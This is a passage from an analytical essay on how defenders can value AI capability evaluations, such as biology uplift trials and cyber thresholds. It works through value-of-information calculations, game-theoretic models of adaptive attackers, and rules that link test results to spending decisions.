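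The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents as well as attacks, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

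The success rate with AI was about a fifth of what forecasters had expected, but their median estimate of the risk fell by only a third. Even that could change what an agency spends. For a programme that would halve the risk of an outbreak costing $1 trillion, the expected benefit fell from $1.5 billion to $1 billion a year, so an agency paying $1.2 billion a year for it should have stopped. But 30 forecasters didn't change their estimates, and the trial had no value for decisions based on those estimates.

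Forecasters also disagreed less afterwards. The middle half of their estimates spanned 0.005% to 1% in the first survey, a 200-fold range, and a much narrower range in the second. Some of this agreement may be conformity, because the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then.

The institute also asked about a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of the people with AI succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%.

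### What a repeat of the trial would be worth

These forecasts are enough for a rough estimate of what a second trial would be worth to a public agency. The example needs several assumptions:

- An outbreak would cost $1 trillion.
- The agency can fund a programme that halves the risk. This is more cautious than the two-thirds reduction in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey.
- The agency currently puts the yearly risk at 0.3%.
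- The trial will find either a fivefold uplift, which would raise the agency's estimate to 0.7%, or no large uplift, which would lower it to 0.2%.

These assumptions determine the chance of finding a large uplift. The average of the agency's possible future estimates, weighted by probability, has to equal its current estimate, or it should already have changed that estimate. The chance of finding a large uplift must therefore be 20%, because 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.3%.

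The programme's expected benefit is now $1.5 billion a year. It would rise to $3.5 billion if the trial found large uplift and fall to $1 billion otherwise. If the programme costs $2 billion a year, the agency should not buy it today. With the trial, there is a 20% chance that the agency will buy the programme and gain a net $1.5 billion, so the trial is worth $0.3 billion.

| Programme's yearly cost | Choice without the trial | Choice with the trial | Value of the trial |
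|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | Buy | Buy whatever it finds | Nothing |
| $1.2 billion | Buy | Buy only if uplift is large | $0.16 billion |
| $1.5 billion | Either | Buy only if uplift is large | $0.4 billion |
| $2 billion | Don't buy | Buy only if uplift is large | $0.3 billion |
| $3 billion | Don't buy | Buy only if uplift is large | $0.1 billion |
| $4 billion | Don't buy | Don't buy whatever it finds | Nothing |

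If the programme costs less than $1 billion or more than $3.5 billion, the trial is worth nothing, because the agency would make the same choice whatever the trial found.

The weakest assumption is the 20% chance of a large uplift. It comes from the arithmetic, and the forecasters would probably put it much lower. Their median prediction for a 2026 repeat was that 7% of people with AI would succeed, rising to 11% by 2030. If the chance of a large uplift is 2%, the trial is worth $30 million to an agency considering the $2 billion programme. An agency that can't settle on a probability can use a limit from the fire-ant slides, which depends only on the highest and lowest possible benefits. By that limit, even perfect information about the programme's benefit is worth at most $0.6 billion a year.

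The 0.2% and 0.7% also come from different questions. When the institute asked forecasters to imagine a repeat with no large uplift, their median estimate was 0.3%. If we use 0.3% instead of 0.2% and keep the 20% chance of a large uplift, the trial is still worth $0.3 billion when the programme costs $2 billion, but it is worth nothing when the programme costs less than $1.5 billion.

The first trial was cheap by comparison. One of its organisers puts the cost at $1.9 million in an account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. At that price, a repeat would pay for itself in this example even if the chance of finding a large uplift were only about one in 800. The organiser estimates that two leading biology question sets cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so a trial isn't unusually expensive for an evaluation. Adding another AI model to a trial costs little once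 the participants are there. Staff were harder to find than money, as the trial took four people more than a year.

### When the test can be wrong

So far, we have assumed that the trial's finding is correct. By a rough calculation, a trial of the same size would detect a true rise from 5% to 25% about 95% of the time. But it could easily miss a smaller rise that is still dangerous.

Suppose that a tripling of novices' odds of success would be enough to raise the outbreak risk to 0.7%. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Suppose also that the trial has a 5% chance of reporting an uplift that doesn't exist. For the $2 billion programme, the trial's value is now:

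0.2 × 0.73 × $1.5 billion − 0.8 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $0.18 billion

The first part is the gain from correctly buying the programme, and the second is the loss from buying it after a false alarm. If the chance of detection were only 36%, as it was in the trial for a doubling of the odds, the value would fall to about $0.07 billion.

An imperfect test can also have no value even when perfect information would. If the programme costs $1.1 billion, perfect information is worth $80 million, because the agency could drop the programme if there were no large uplift. But after a negative result from the 73% test, there is still a 7% chance that it missed a real uplift. The programme's expected benefit is then $1.17 billion, which exceeds its cost, so the agency should keep buying it whatever the result.

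A better-designed study can therefore be worth more than repeating the first trial. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, to measure how many novices succeed without AI, or longer trials, to give participants time to finish. The first trial already provides some data on novices working without AI, few of whom succeeded.

### Which uncertainty to test

Evaluators often judge a test by how much it reveals about a risk. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) takes this approach, drawing on workshops that the European Commission's AI Office organised. By its standard, a test that models already pass easily has little value, and so does one so hard that it can't register their progress. Murray and colleagues similarly want researchers to run the experiments that would most change the uncertainty about a risk. They suggest two ways to find them:

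- Run a sensitivity analysis, which varies each parameter in turn to see which has the most influence on the upper estimate of the risk.
- Look for the disagreements between experts that affect the total most, which will probably concern quantities more often than probabilities.

They already use a simple version of this reasoning to save their experts' time. In their cyber models, they don't ask experts how AI changes a stage that attackers pass more than 85% of the time without it, because even a perfect AI system could raise the overall chance of success by at most 18% by improving that stage.

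However, the parameter that most affects the size of a risk may not affect the choice between controls. Suppose a hospital has set aside money for one of two controls that cost the same. It expects either 10 or 100 attacks a year, with equal probability, and each successful attack costs $1 million. A phishing control would stop 1% of all attacks from succeeding. Faster patching would stop either 0.5% or 2%, with equal probability, depending on how much AI helps attackers exploit software flaws.

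Learning the number of attacks is worth nothing to the hospital, even though a sensitivity analysis would rank that number first because it varies tenfold. More attacks make both controls more valuable in the same proportion, so patching remains the better choice on average. Learning how much AI helps with software flaws is worth about $140,000 a year, because the hospital would switch to the phishing control if patching stopped only 0.5% of attacks. The number of attacks might matter if the hospital could also keep the money instead of buying either control. Researchers therefore need to know a defender's options before they can say which test would help.

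Finkel, who spent years trying to persuade US regulators to use these methods, thinks regulators usually work in the opposite order, studying a problem at length before they consider solutions. Research managers may ask officials which problems matter most, but a big problem doesn't need much more research if its solution is obvious or if no study could reduce the uncertainties.

*Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) shows how software might rank many uncertainties at once. The program uses a language model to read a US biodefence report and extract chains of events that lead to harm. The program then merges events with nearly the same meaning, uses a language model to estimate the probabilities and damage, and calculates the value of learning about each event.

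The top two of the 27 events in the ranking were "unmitigated first-wave transmission" and "uncontrolled first wave", which look like the same event under two names. The event most clearly about AI, the spread of tailored anti-vaccine content, ranked 25th. This version of the method can't support advising an agency to study its vaccine delays before paying for another AI evaluation, though a better version might. Marx, who isn't a biosecurity expert, built it in a weekend with an AI programming agent and warns against basing decisions on its rankings.

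### Comparing research on different catastrophes

To put a dollar value on a test, an agency also has to put one on human lives, and estimates of what it is worth to prevent a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids this by comparing how much each option reduces the chance of a global catastrophic risk (GCR) per dollar. Suppose the best option before research costs c_b and reduces the yearly probability of catastrophe by r_b, and the best option after it costs c_a and reduces the probability by r_a. The value of the research is then:

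E[c_b × (r_a / r_b) − c_a]

In an invented example, the best known option costs $1 billion and cuts the yearly probability by one in a million. Researchers then find another that costs $2 billion and cuts it by three in a million. At the first option's rate, that reduction would have cost $3 billion, so the research was worth up to $1 billion.

Barrett illustrates the method with two defences. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion, and storing a year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion. If the analysis covers only asteroids and comets, tracking is almost certainly the better value, and perfect information is worth $400 million. Stored food would also help people survive a nuclear war. When Barrett includes that risk, food storage has an 80% chance of being the better value, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. Similarly, an agency that considers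 only AI-enabled attacks could undervalue a vaccine programme that also protects against natural pandemics.

One important limit for defenders is that the framework assumes money is available for whichever option gives the best value, even at $1.8 trillion. Barrett also notes that the formula can give a positive value to research that doesn't change which option is best. An agency deciding whether to fund one fixed programme should use the standard formulas, which give such research no value. Barrett's model also leaves out timing, although when to do research or act can matter a great deal.

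### Acting now or waiting for the result

Finkel counts any harm that occurs while a defender waits for a study as part of the study's cost. Whether the defender loses anything by waiting depends on what it would have done otherwise. An agency that wouldn't buy the $2 billion programme without a trial loses nothing by waiting for one. If the programme costs $1.2 billion, the agency should buy it on current evidence, and it loses $0.3 billion in expected benefits for each year it waits.

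The agency can often avoid this delay by starting the programme while the trial runs, then stopping the programme if the trial finds no large uplift. This doesn't work for spending the agency can't reverse, such as a factory or a multi-year contract. For that spending, waiting has option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until the agency knows more.

Suppose the programme costs $1.2 billion for each year of protection and would be useful for the next five years. It may take time to build, and the agency can't stop it after committing. The trial takes one year. The table shows the expected net benefit over the five years.

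| Years to build | Commit now | Wait for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.5 billion | $1.84 billion |
| 2 | $0.9 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 3 | $0.6 billion | $0.46 billion |

The agency should wait if the programme can start working immediately, but commit now if it takes three years to build. If it takes two years, the choices are almost equal. A longer build leaves fewer years of protection, so waiting gives up a larger share of them. If the agency could start at once and still stop after a disappointing trial, the result would be $2.14 billion, better than any figure in the table.

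The table also assumes that the trial's finding stays true for five years, which is very unlikely for AI. In the first trial, participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. METR counts four new frontier models during the study. If a negative finding is reliable for only six months, an agency that waits a year for it may learn only that last year's models were safe. A finding of large uplift stays reliable for longer, because later models will probably be at least as capable.

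METR proposes trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. This proposal applies only where a company can tighten its safeguards after a trial finds a problem, and where the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* lists irreversible change among the features that make some policy problems hard for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Releasing an open-weight model ends the developer's option not to release it, so the developer has a reason to wait for the trial, even though a defender may have a reason to act without waiting.

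METR also separates the decision to develop a safeguard from the decision to use it. Filters against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that starts only after a trial reveals a problem must either go months without protection or delay its model. Starting early also gives the developer time to make the filters block fewer harmless scientific questions.

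In the table, a programme that takes three years to build is worth at most $0.6 billion. If an agency prepared it in advance, so that it could start as soon as the trial ended, the programme would be worth $1.84 billion. The agency should therefore be willing to pay up to $1.24 billion for the preparation, provided that attackers don't change their plans in response.

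## What changes when attackers respond to the defence?

A criminal group or a terrorist can study how a defender has spent its money, then switch to another target, method or day. A defence may therefore prevent much less harm than a calculation with fixed attack probabilities suggests. Fixed probabilities suit hazards like hail, which is no more likely to hit a field because the field next to it is protected. Attackers' ability to adapt also makes some AI test results more useful than others.

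### The dispute over the US bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer-based assessment of terrorist attacks with 28 biological agents, intended to guide biodefence planning. It used an event tree, which divides an attack into successive events and gives each possible outcome a probability. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use.

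In 2008, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a critical review of the DHS assessment. It objected that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events, an approach appropriate only for hazards like natural disasters. In the committee's view, analysts should calculate the probability that an attacker chooses a course of action from what the attacker wants and can observe. The committee also reported mathematical errors and needless complexity, and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

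One replacement proposed in the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* has three steps. The government chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. A vaccine helps in the third step only if the government stockpiled it in the first.

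Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, drew an analogy with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The analogy is only partly fair, because any particular plot is unlikely in advance and a risk assessment has to add up many such plots. A stronger objection is that the event tree's probabilities stay fixed when defences change. If the government stockpiles anthrax vaccine, the tree still has the same share of terrorists choosing anthrax, so it overstates how much the vaccine helps.

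In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. It said that only one of the alleged errors was real, that this error hadn't affected the results, and that experts disagreed about whether event trees suit terrorism. It also objected that the committee's models assume attackers know which choices will do the most damage, which it said even the US government couldn't always predict after years of sophisticated modelling. A realistic model would need data on the damage terrorists *expect*, which DHS didn't have.

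This last objection is good but may weaken over time, because AI that helps attackers plan would make them more like the well-informed attackers in the committee's models. The committee's own criticism also applies to newer work. Righetti's rate of radicalisation and SaferAI's number of attackers are both inputs, so neither changes in response to what a defender buys.

### When attackers know more than defenders

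Expert probabilities can mislead a defender even when the experts are well calibrated. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows this with small invented examples. In one, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

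On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and if it wouldn't, the attacker tries A. Protecting only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting partly against both saves 576,000. The experts' estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but they left out how much research the attacker could do first. An AI system that can rehearse an attack on a copy of the target's software makes this research easier.

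Past records can mislead too. Brown and Cox imagine a history in which some attackers are elite and others ordinary:

| Successful attacks | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the last row will strengthen defences against A. But both kinds of attacker succeed about twice as often with B, so pushing them from A to B would roughly double their success rate. A hospital that ranks entry routes by its own incident records could make the same mistake if the most skilled groups favour one route.

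Ezell, who had co-written an article defending the DHS approach, answered that analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about that last point, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the method fails in practice. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with what it knows and chooses the defence that does best in the worst of those cases.

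### A game with two targets

Game theory can replace the guessed probabilities with a model of the attacker's choice. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) and *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) study a defender who divides limited resources among several sites. The defender moves first, and the attacker then strikes whichever site offers the greatest gain.

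In the simplest version, the attacker and defender place the same value on each target. The attacker's expected gain from a target is its value multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds, and the defender wants to minimise the largest of these gains. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) shows that the defender should equalise the expected loss across all the targets it defends, and leave a target undefended if its expected loss is already lower.

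Suppose two targets are worth 10 and 6, an attack on either succeeds with probability 1/(1 + spending), and the budget is 4. If the defender spends x on the first target and y on the second, the best split satisfies:

10 / (1 + x) = 6 / (1 + y), where x + y = 4

The solution is 2.75 on the first target and 1.25 on the second, and the expected loss is 2.67 whichever one the attacker chooses.

A defender who ignored the attacker's response might spend the whole budget on the first target, because an attacker would strike there if nothing were defended. The expected loss there would fall from 10 to 2, an apparent saving of 8. But the attacker would switch to the second target, where the expected loss is 6, so the real saving would be 4. An attacker's move to another target or method after a defender has strengthened one is called displacement.

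AI can change the best split, but only if it helps more at one target than at the other:

| Effect of AI | Best split | Loss with the best split | Loss with the old split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 and 1.25 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Doubles success at both targets | 2.75 and 1.25 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Doubles success at the second target only | 1.73 and 2.27 | 3.67 | 5.33 |

If AI doubles success at both targets, one more unit of spending would remove 0.76 of expected loss instead of 0.38. This gives the defender a reason to ask for a bigger budget, but not to move money between the targets. A single overall capability score therefore can't help a defender divide a budget, however accurate it is.

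If AI helps only at the second target, an evaluation that reveals this saves the defender 1.67, the difference between 5.33 and 3.67. Before the evaluation, though, the defender doesn't know whether AI has this effect. If the chance is 10%, the evaluation is worth about 0.17. If the chance is 50%, it is worth about 0.49, less than half of 1.67, because a defender facing even odds would already have moved some money to the second target as a precaution.

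### When attackers want something else

Attackers may value targets differently from defenders. Bier (2005), in an earlier account of the same game, notes that some landmarks matter more to terrorists than the economic damage would suggest, because they are symbols. In that model, the defender knows only a probability distribution over the attacker's values.

A defender can make a target too secure, because the attacker may then switch to one where the expected loss is higher. Suppose an attacker values two hospital systems equally and attacks whichever is easier to breach. Attacks on the first system succeed 50% of the time, the hospital loses 10 if one does, and it has no way to make that system more secure. Attacks on the second succeed 60% of the time, and the hospital loses 6 if one does. The attacker chooses the second, so the expected loss is 3.6. If a free patch cuts the second system's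 probability of a breach to 40%, the attacker switches to the first, and the expected loss rises to 5.

Strengthening one system can push attackers toward another that matters more, so defenders should check where attackers would go next before paying for the work. A hospital should still rarely leave a patch uninstalled for this reason, because it would have to be very sure of what its attackers want.

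### Capability, intent and rationality

A defender can try to learn what attackers can do, what they want, or whether they respond to defences. AI evaluations mostly help with the first. Wang (2013) notes in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries* that intelligence experts generally consider capability at least as important as intent, yet game-theoretic models had mostly dealt with intent.

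Wang and Bier (2016), in *Quantifying Adversary Capabilities to Inform Defensive Resource Allocation*, add capability to the game with a contest success function, a formula from economics that makes the outcome depend on both sides' strength. The most common version, which Hausken (2014), in *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, also uses, gives the attacker's chance of success as:

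q = Sᵐ / (Sᵐ + sᵐ)

Here S is the attacker's effort, s is the defender's, and m measures how much the outcome depends on the difference between them. If m is 0, effort makes no difference. Suppose AI doubles an attacker's effective effort from 1 to 2 while the defender's stays at 2. The attacker's chance of success rises from 33% to 50% if m is 1, but from 11% to 50% if m is 3. The same improvement in capability can therefore matter much more when skill decides the contest than when luck does.

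In a two-target example, Wang and Bier find that a defender with a poor estimate of an attacker's capability may not need a precise assessment of the attacker's intent. A simple case shows one way this could happen. An attacker will strike one of two targets, each worth 10, and the defender has 2 units to spend. If m is 1 and the attacker's effort is 2, a defender who doesn't know the target should spend 1 unit on each and expect to lose 6.67. A defender who knows the target can spend both units there and expect to lose 5, so knowing the target is worth 1.67. But if the attacker's effort is either 0.1 or 20, and the defender can't tell which, knowing the target is worth only 0.43, because the weak attacker will probably fail and the strong one will probably succeed however the defender divides the units. Hausken similarly finds that the best level of defence first rises and then falls as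 the attacker's resources grow.

This result gives some support to paying for capability evaluations before gathering detailed intelligence about motives. But it comes from a model with two targets, and an AI test measures only part of an attacker's capability.

In *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, Nikoofal and Gümüs compare the value of knowing an attacker's preferences with that of knowing whether the attacker is strategic. Their strategic attacker agrees with the defender about what each target is worth and considers the defences when choosing one. Their non-strategic attacker strikes a favourite target however well it is defended, although the defences still affect how much effort the attacker makes.

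Research comparing strategic and non-strategic attackers finds that knowing which type to expect is worth more than knowing the non-strategic attacker's favourite target. The defender should spread its budget so that no target stands out if the attacker is strategic, but concentrate it on the few targets with the highest expected loss if the attacker is non-strategic. Only a strategic attacker chooses targets in response to spending, so the defender also needs to know whether it can influence that choice. Both kinds of information lose their value once the budget is large enough.

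A defender who can't tell whether an attacker is strategic should probably assume that it is. Using data on 47 US urban areas, Shan and Zhuang find that models with a strategic attacker generally lead to smaller losses, even when the attacker is considerably more likely to be non-strategic. The two-target example shows why. If attacks fell on each target half of the time regardless of its defences, the best split would be 2.38 and 1.62, with an average loss of 2.62. A defender who wrongly expected a strategic attacker would lose only slightly more, 2.67. But a defender who wrongly expected a non-strategic attacker would lose 2.96, compared with 2.67 if it had planned for a strategic one.

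### How much displacement happens?

The best-known evidence comes from airports. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate the effects of six policies. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced attacks in which terrorists seized a building and held hostages, but assassinations increased in the long run. Later research found that as governments protected official and military targets better, terrorists turned more to businesses and private individuals.

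Metal detectors may still have been worth the money despite these findings. To work out the net benefit of a control, a defender has to take the harm it prevented and subtract the harm done by the new attacks. In a hypothetical case, a control prevents ten attacks a year that would have cost $1 million each, and the attackers carry out six others instead. If those also cost $1 million each, the control still saves $4 million a year. If they cost $2 million each, it does $2 million of net harm a year. Counting only the prevented attacks would give a saving of $10 million a year in both cases.

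Displacement can also make separate defenders spend too much. Bier shows that when each target has its own owner, every owner has a reason to push attackers towards the others, which leads to a "security race". A single authority responsible for all the targets would spend less in total, and the combined cost of defences and attacks would be lower. This effect runs opposite to defenders' tendency to spend too little when much of the harm falls on others. A subsidy makes most sense for measures that stop attacks or limit their damage, and least for those that mainly divert attackers to other targets.

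Bier finds that a central defender with very many similar targets should protect none of them individually, because each is so unlikely to be attacked. The defender would do better to make attacking more costly in general. Powell likewise considers spending on intelligence, border defence and counterterrorism, which protects every site at once if it succeeds. In cyber, fixing widely shared software similarly protects many targets. An AI developer's safeguards do too, until attackers respond by switching to an open-weight model.

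However, Bier's model allows the attacker only one attack, on the grounds that a single attempt may exhaust the attacker's resources or lead to capture. This is reasonable for a bioterrorist, but much less so for a criminal with AI agents. Each run in the Zero Energy test cost under $200, and at that price an attacker may not need to choose between two hospitals. Strengthening one doesn't send the attacker to the other if the attacker was going to try both anyway. In the two-target example, the best split against an attacker who strikes both is 2.38 and 1.62, the same as for storms. Cheap, automated attacks therefore reduce the problem of defences diverting attackers to other targets, although they increase the total harm.

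### Publishing results and plans

Bier and her co-authors found that the defender prefers to make its allocation public, because it can steer an attacker only if the attacker sees the defences. In the two-target example, publishing the best split doesn't help the attacker, because the expected gain is 2.67 at either target. Publishing a bad split would show the attacker where to strike.

In other models, secrecy helps the defender. Hausken cites Bernhardt and Polborn's finding that a country with similarly valuable targets should conceal its defences and distribute them at random. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) studies a defender who knows its own weaknesses better than the attacker does. This defender faces a dilemma, because spending heavily on a weak site can reveal its weakness.

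Better-informed attackers can succeed more often even if they attack less often. In Brown and Cox's example with plans A and B, an attacker who can't do any research always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can research both plans attacks only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds, so the defender is worse off. Brown and Cox suggest that better-informed attackers may even be less of a threat because they will abandon plans they learn would fail, but in this example the abandoned attacks would have failed anyway.

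For an AI evaluation, much depends on who would otherwise know the result and how quickly defenders can act on it. Suppose again that AI doubles success at the second target only, and that the defender starts with the old split of 2.75 and 1.25:

| Who knows about the effect of AI | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Only the defender | 2.67 |
| Both sides, and the defender has moved its money | 3.67 |
| Neither side | 4.00 |
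| Both sides, but the defender can't move its money yet | 5.33 |
| Only the attacker | 5.33 |

The "neither side" figure is calculated as if the attacker sees no difference between the targets and picks one at random. In the first row, the defender keeps almost the same split but makes the first target look slightly easier, so that the attacker goes there and gets no benefit from AI.

Publishing an evaluation helps most when attackers would find out anyway. Attackers can run their own tests on a model that is already public, so keeping an evaluation secret mainly keeps defenders ignorant. If the model is unreleased, the developer can tell defenders first and publish after they have had time to respond. A software patch for a cyber threat might take days or weeks, but a vaccine stockpile could take years to build, and a detailed account of which step of a biological attack AI makes easier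 could help attackers throughout that time.

How much detail testers publish also matters. A headline that AI doubles attackers' success everywhere gives them no reason to change targets, but it doesn't help defenders divide their budgets either. Results for each stage of an attack would be more useful to both. Testers could publish the overall score and share the stage-by-stage results privately with the organisations that can fix the weaknesses, although a warning sent to thousands of hospitals is unlikely to stay private.

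## What rule should link a result to a spending decision?

Suppose a public health agency has money for one new programme. It can expand disease surveillance, which looks for unusual outbreaks of any kind, or stockpile a vaccine against one virus that AI might help novices make. The table shows invented net benefits, in billions of dollars a year, for three levels of uplift.

| | Low uplift | Medium uplift | High uplift |
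|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Vaccine stockpile | −2 | 3 | 5 |

Surveillance also catches natural outbreaks, so it pays for itself even if AI gives attackers little help. The stockpile pays for itself only if uplift is medium or high. A trial has just produced a best estimate of medium uplift, and the agency puts the chances of low, medium and high uplift at 20%, 50% and 30%.

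The agency could buy nothing, the stockpile or surveillance, and there is a respectable rule behind each of these choices.

### Agreeing the response in advance

Suppose the agency had set a capability threshold, agreeing to buy the stockpile once a trial showed high uplift. The latest result is below that threshold, so the agency buys nothing.

The agency can act on a threshold quickly, because it doesn't have to estimate the number of terrorists or deaths after every trial. Once it has committed to the threshold publicly, it also can't easily explain away a result. In February 2025, RAND and NTI held a workshop in Paris on AI and biosecurity with about 25 experts. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants favoured "if–then" thresholds because these allow timely action even when nobody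 can quantify the full risk. RAND's summary of the project, *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, reports that they wanted concrete triggers with predefined responses. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) describes a similar recommendation from the US National Academies, as an alternative to blanket restrictions on research.

The speed of the decision matters because AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than double during a six-month argument about how to respond.

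AI developers have the most experience with thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring after finding that its Astra model might be Critical for cyber. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

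The threshold explains why OpenAI used that computing power, but it doesn't show how much risk the monitoring removes, or whether another safeguard would remove more for the same price. The public health agency has the same problem because its threshold concerns only the stockpile, so the agency never considers surveillance, which would have been worth buying at any level of uplift.

A defender also can't simply adopt a developer's threshold. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks on hardened systems. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated takeover of a company network that follows best practice, with every patch installed and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A hospital with unpatched servers could be in serious trouble long before any model reaches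 that level. The thresholds also focus on help for less skilled attackers and generally leave out the most skilled groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

It also isn't always obvious when a model has crossed a threshold. Several companies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers still have to judge what those words mean. It says a single evaluation is unlikely to settle the question, and that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would.

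A company can also change the rule itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi objected that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

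A company shouldn't keep following a threshold it can't measure, but other defenders can't plan much around a promise the company can rewrite. A public agency could make its own threshold firmer by putting the money in a reserve, with release conditions written into law.

### Recalculating the expected loss

An agency that compares expected results would buy the stockpile, because at the stated chances its average net benefit is $2.6 billion a year, compared with $2.1 billion for surveillance.

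This rule puts every defence on the same scale, and it lets the agency adjust to a result that falls short of any threshold. The agency updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(uplift level | result) = P(result | uplift level) × P(uplift level) / P(result)

Suppose a second trial finds no significant uplift. A trial of that size would give this result 90% of the time if uplift were low, 60% if it were medium and 20% if it were high. Multiplying these figures by the agency's earlier probabilities gives 0.18, 0.30 and 0.06, which add up to 0.54. Dividing each by 0.54 gives new probabilities of 33% for low uplift, 56% for medium and 11% for high. With these probabilities, surveillance is worth $1.78 billion a year and the stockpile $1.56 billion, so the agency should switch to surveillance.

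One ambiguous trial reversed the decision because the original choice was close. If the ratio between the chances of medium and high uplift stays the same, the stockpile is the better choice only while the chance of low uplift is below about 31%. The agency first estimated that chance at 20%, and few experts would claim they could estimate it precisely enough to distinguish 20% from 31%.

Better measurement would help, but the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, found no widely accepted frameworks for measuring how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking how those abilities change.

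Philosophers have had much the same argument about climate policy. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes the worry that a policy which looks best on one set of probabilities could be catastrophic on another set that the evidence doesn't rule out. It also cites John Broome's view that policymakers should make the best estimates they can and maximise expected value anyway. Broome has a point, because an agency that refuses to state probabilities still has to buy something. If it chooses surveillance over the stockpile, it is acting as if the chance of low uplift were above 31%.

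### Choosing what works across the estimates

Some spending decisions don't depend on which estimate is right. In the earlier ransomware example, faster patching is worth buying if each attempt has more than a 0.6% chance of success, so the hospital should buy it whether the human experts (5%) or the simulated ones (1.5%) are right. Better backups break even at 3%, so they are worth buying only if the human experts are right.

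Multi-factor authentication probably belongs with patching, since it makes a stolen password less useful whether a person or an AI agent stole it.

Robust decision-making (RDM) is a way to look for such purchases when there are many uncertainties. Researchers at RAND developed it around 2000. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to test plans against a huge number of possible futures instead of trying to predict the right one. Mogensen and Thorstad explain the steps through an early study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert:

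1. Build a model of how the policies would work. The researchers simulated many people and firms making decisions about energy.
2. Choose the plans to compare, in this case a carbon tax, subsidies for new technology, or both.
3. Set a plausible range for each uncertain number, then generate many combinations. The study used 1,611.
4. Narrow these down to the uncertainties that matter most for the decision, and compare the plans in each resulting scenario.
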